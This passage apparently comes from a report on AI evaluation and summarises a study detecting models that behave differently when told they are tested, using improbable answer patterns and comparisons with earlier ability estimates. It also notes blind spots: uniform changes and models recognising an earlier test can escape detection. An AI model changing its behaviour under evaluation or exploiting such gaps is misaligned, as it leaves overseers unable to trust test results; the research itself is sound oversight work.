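Patterns within a model's answers can also help reveal that it behaves differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for improbable combinations of results, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this check caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items. A model that became more cautious on every item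 could still produce a normal-looking pattern.

To detect that kind of uniform change, they compared the model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This requires a trustworthy earlier result, and a difference could also mean that the company had replaced the model. If the model also recognised the earlier test, both estimates would be too high and the comparison might show no change.
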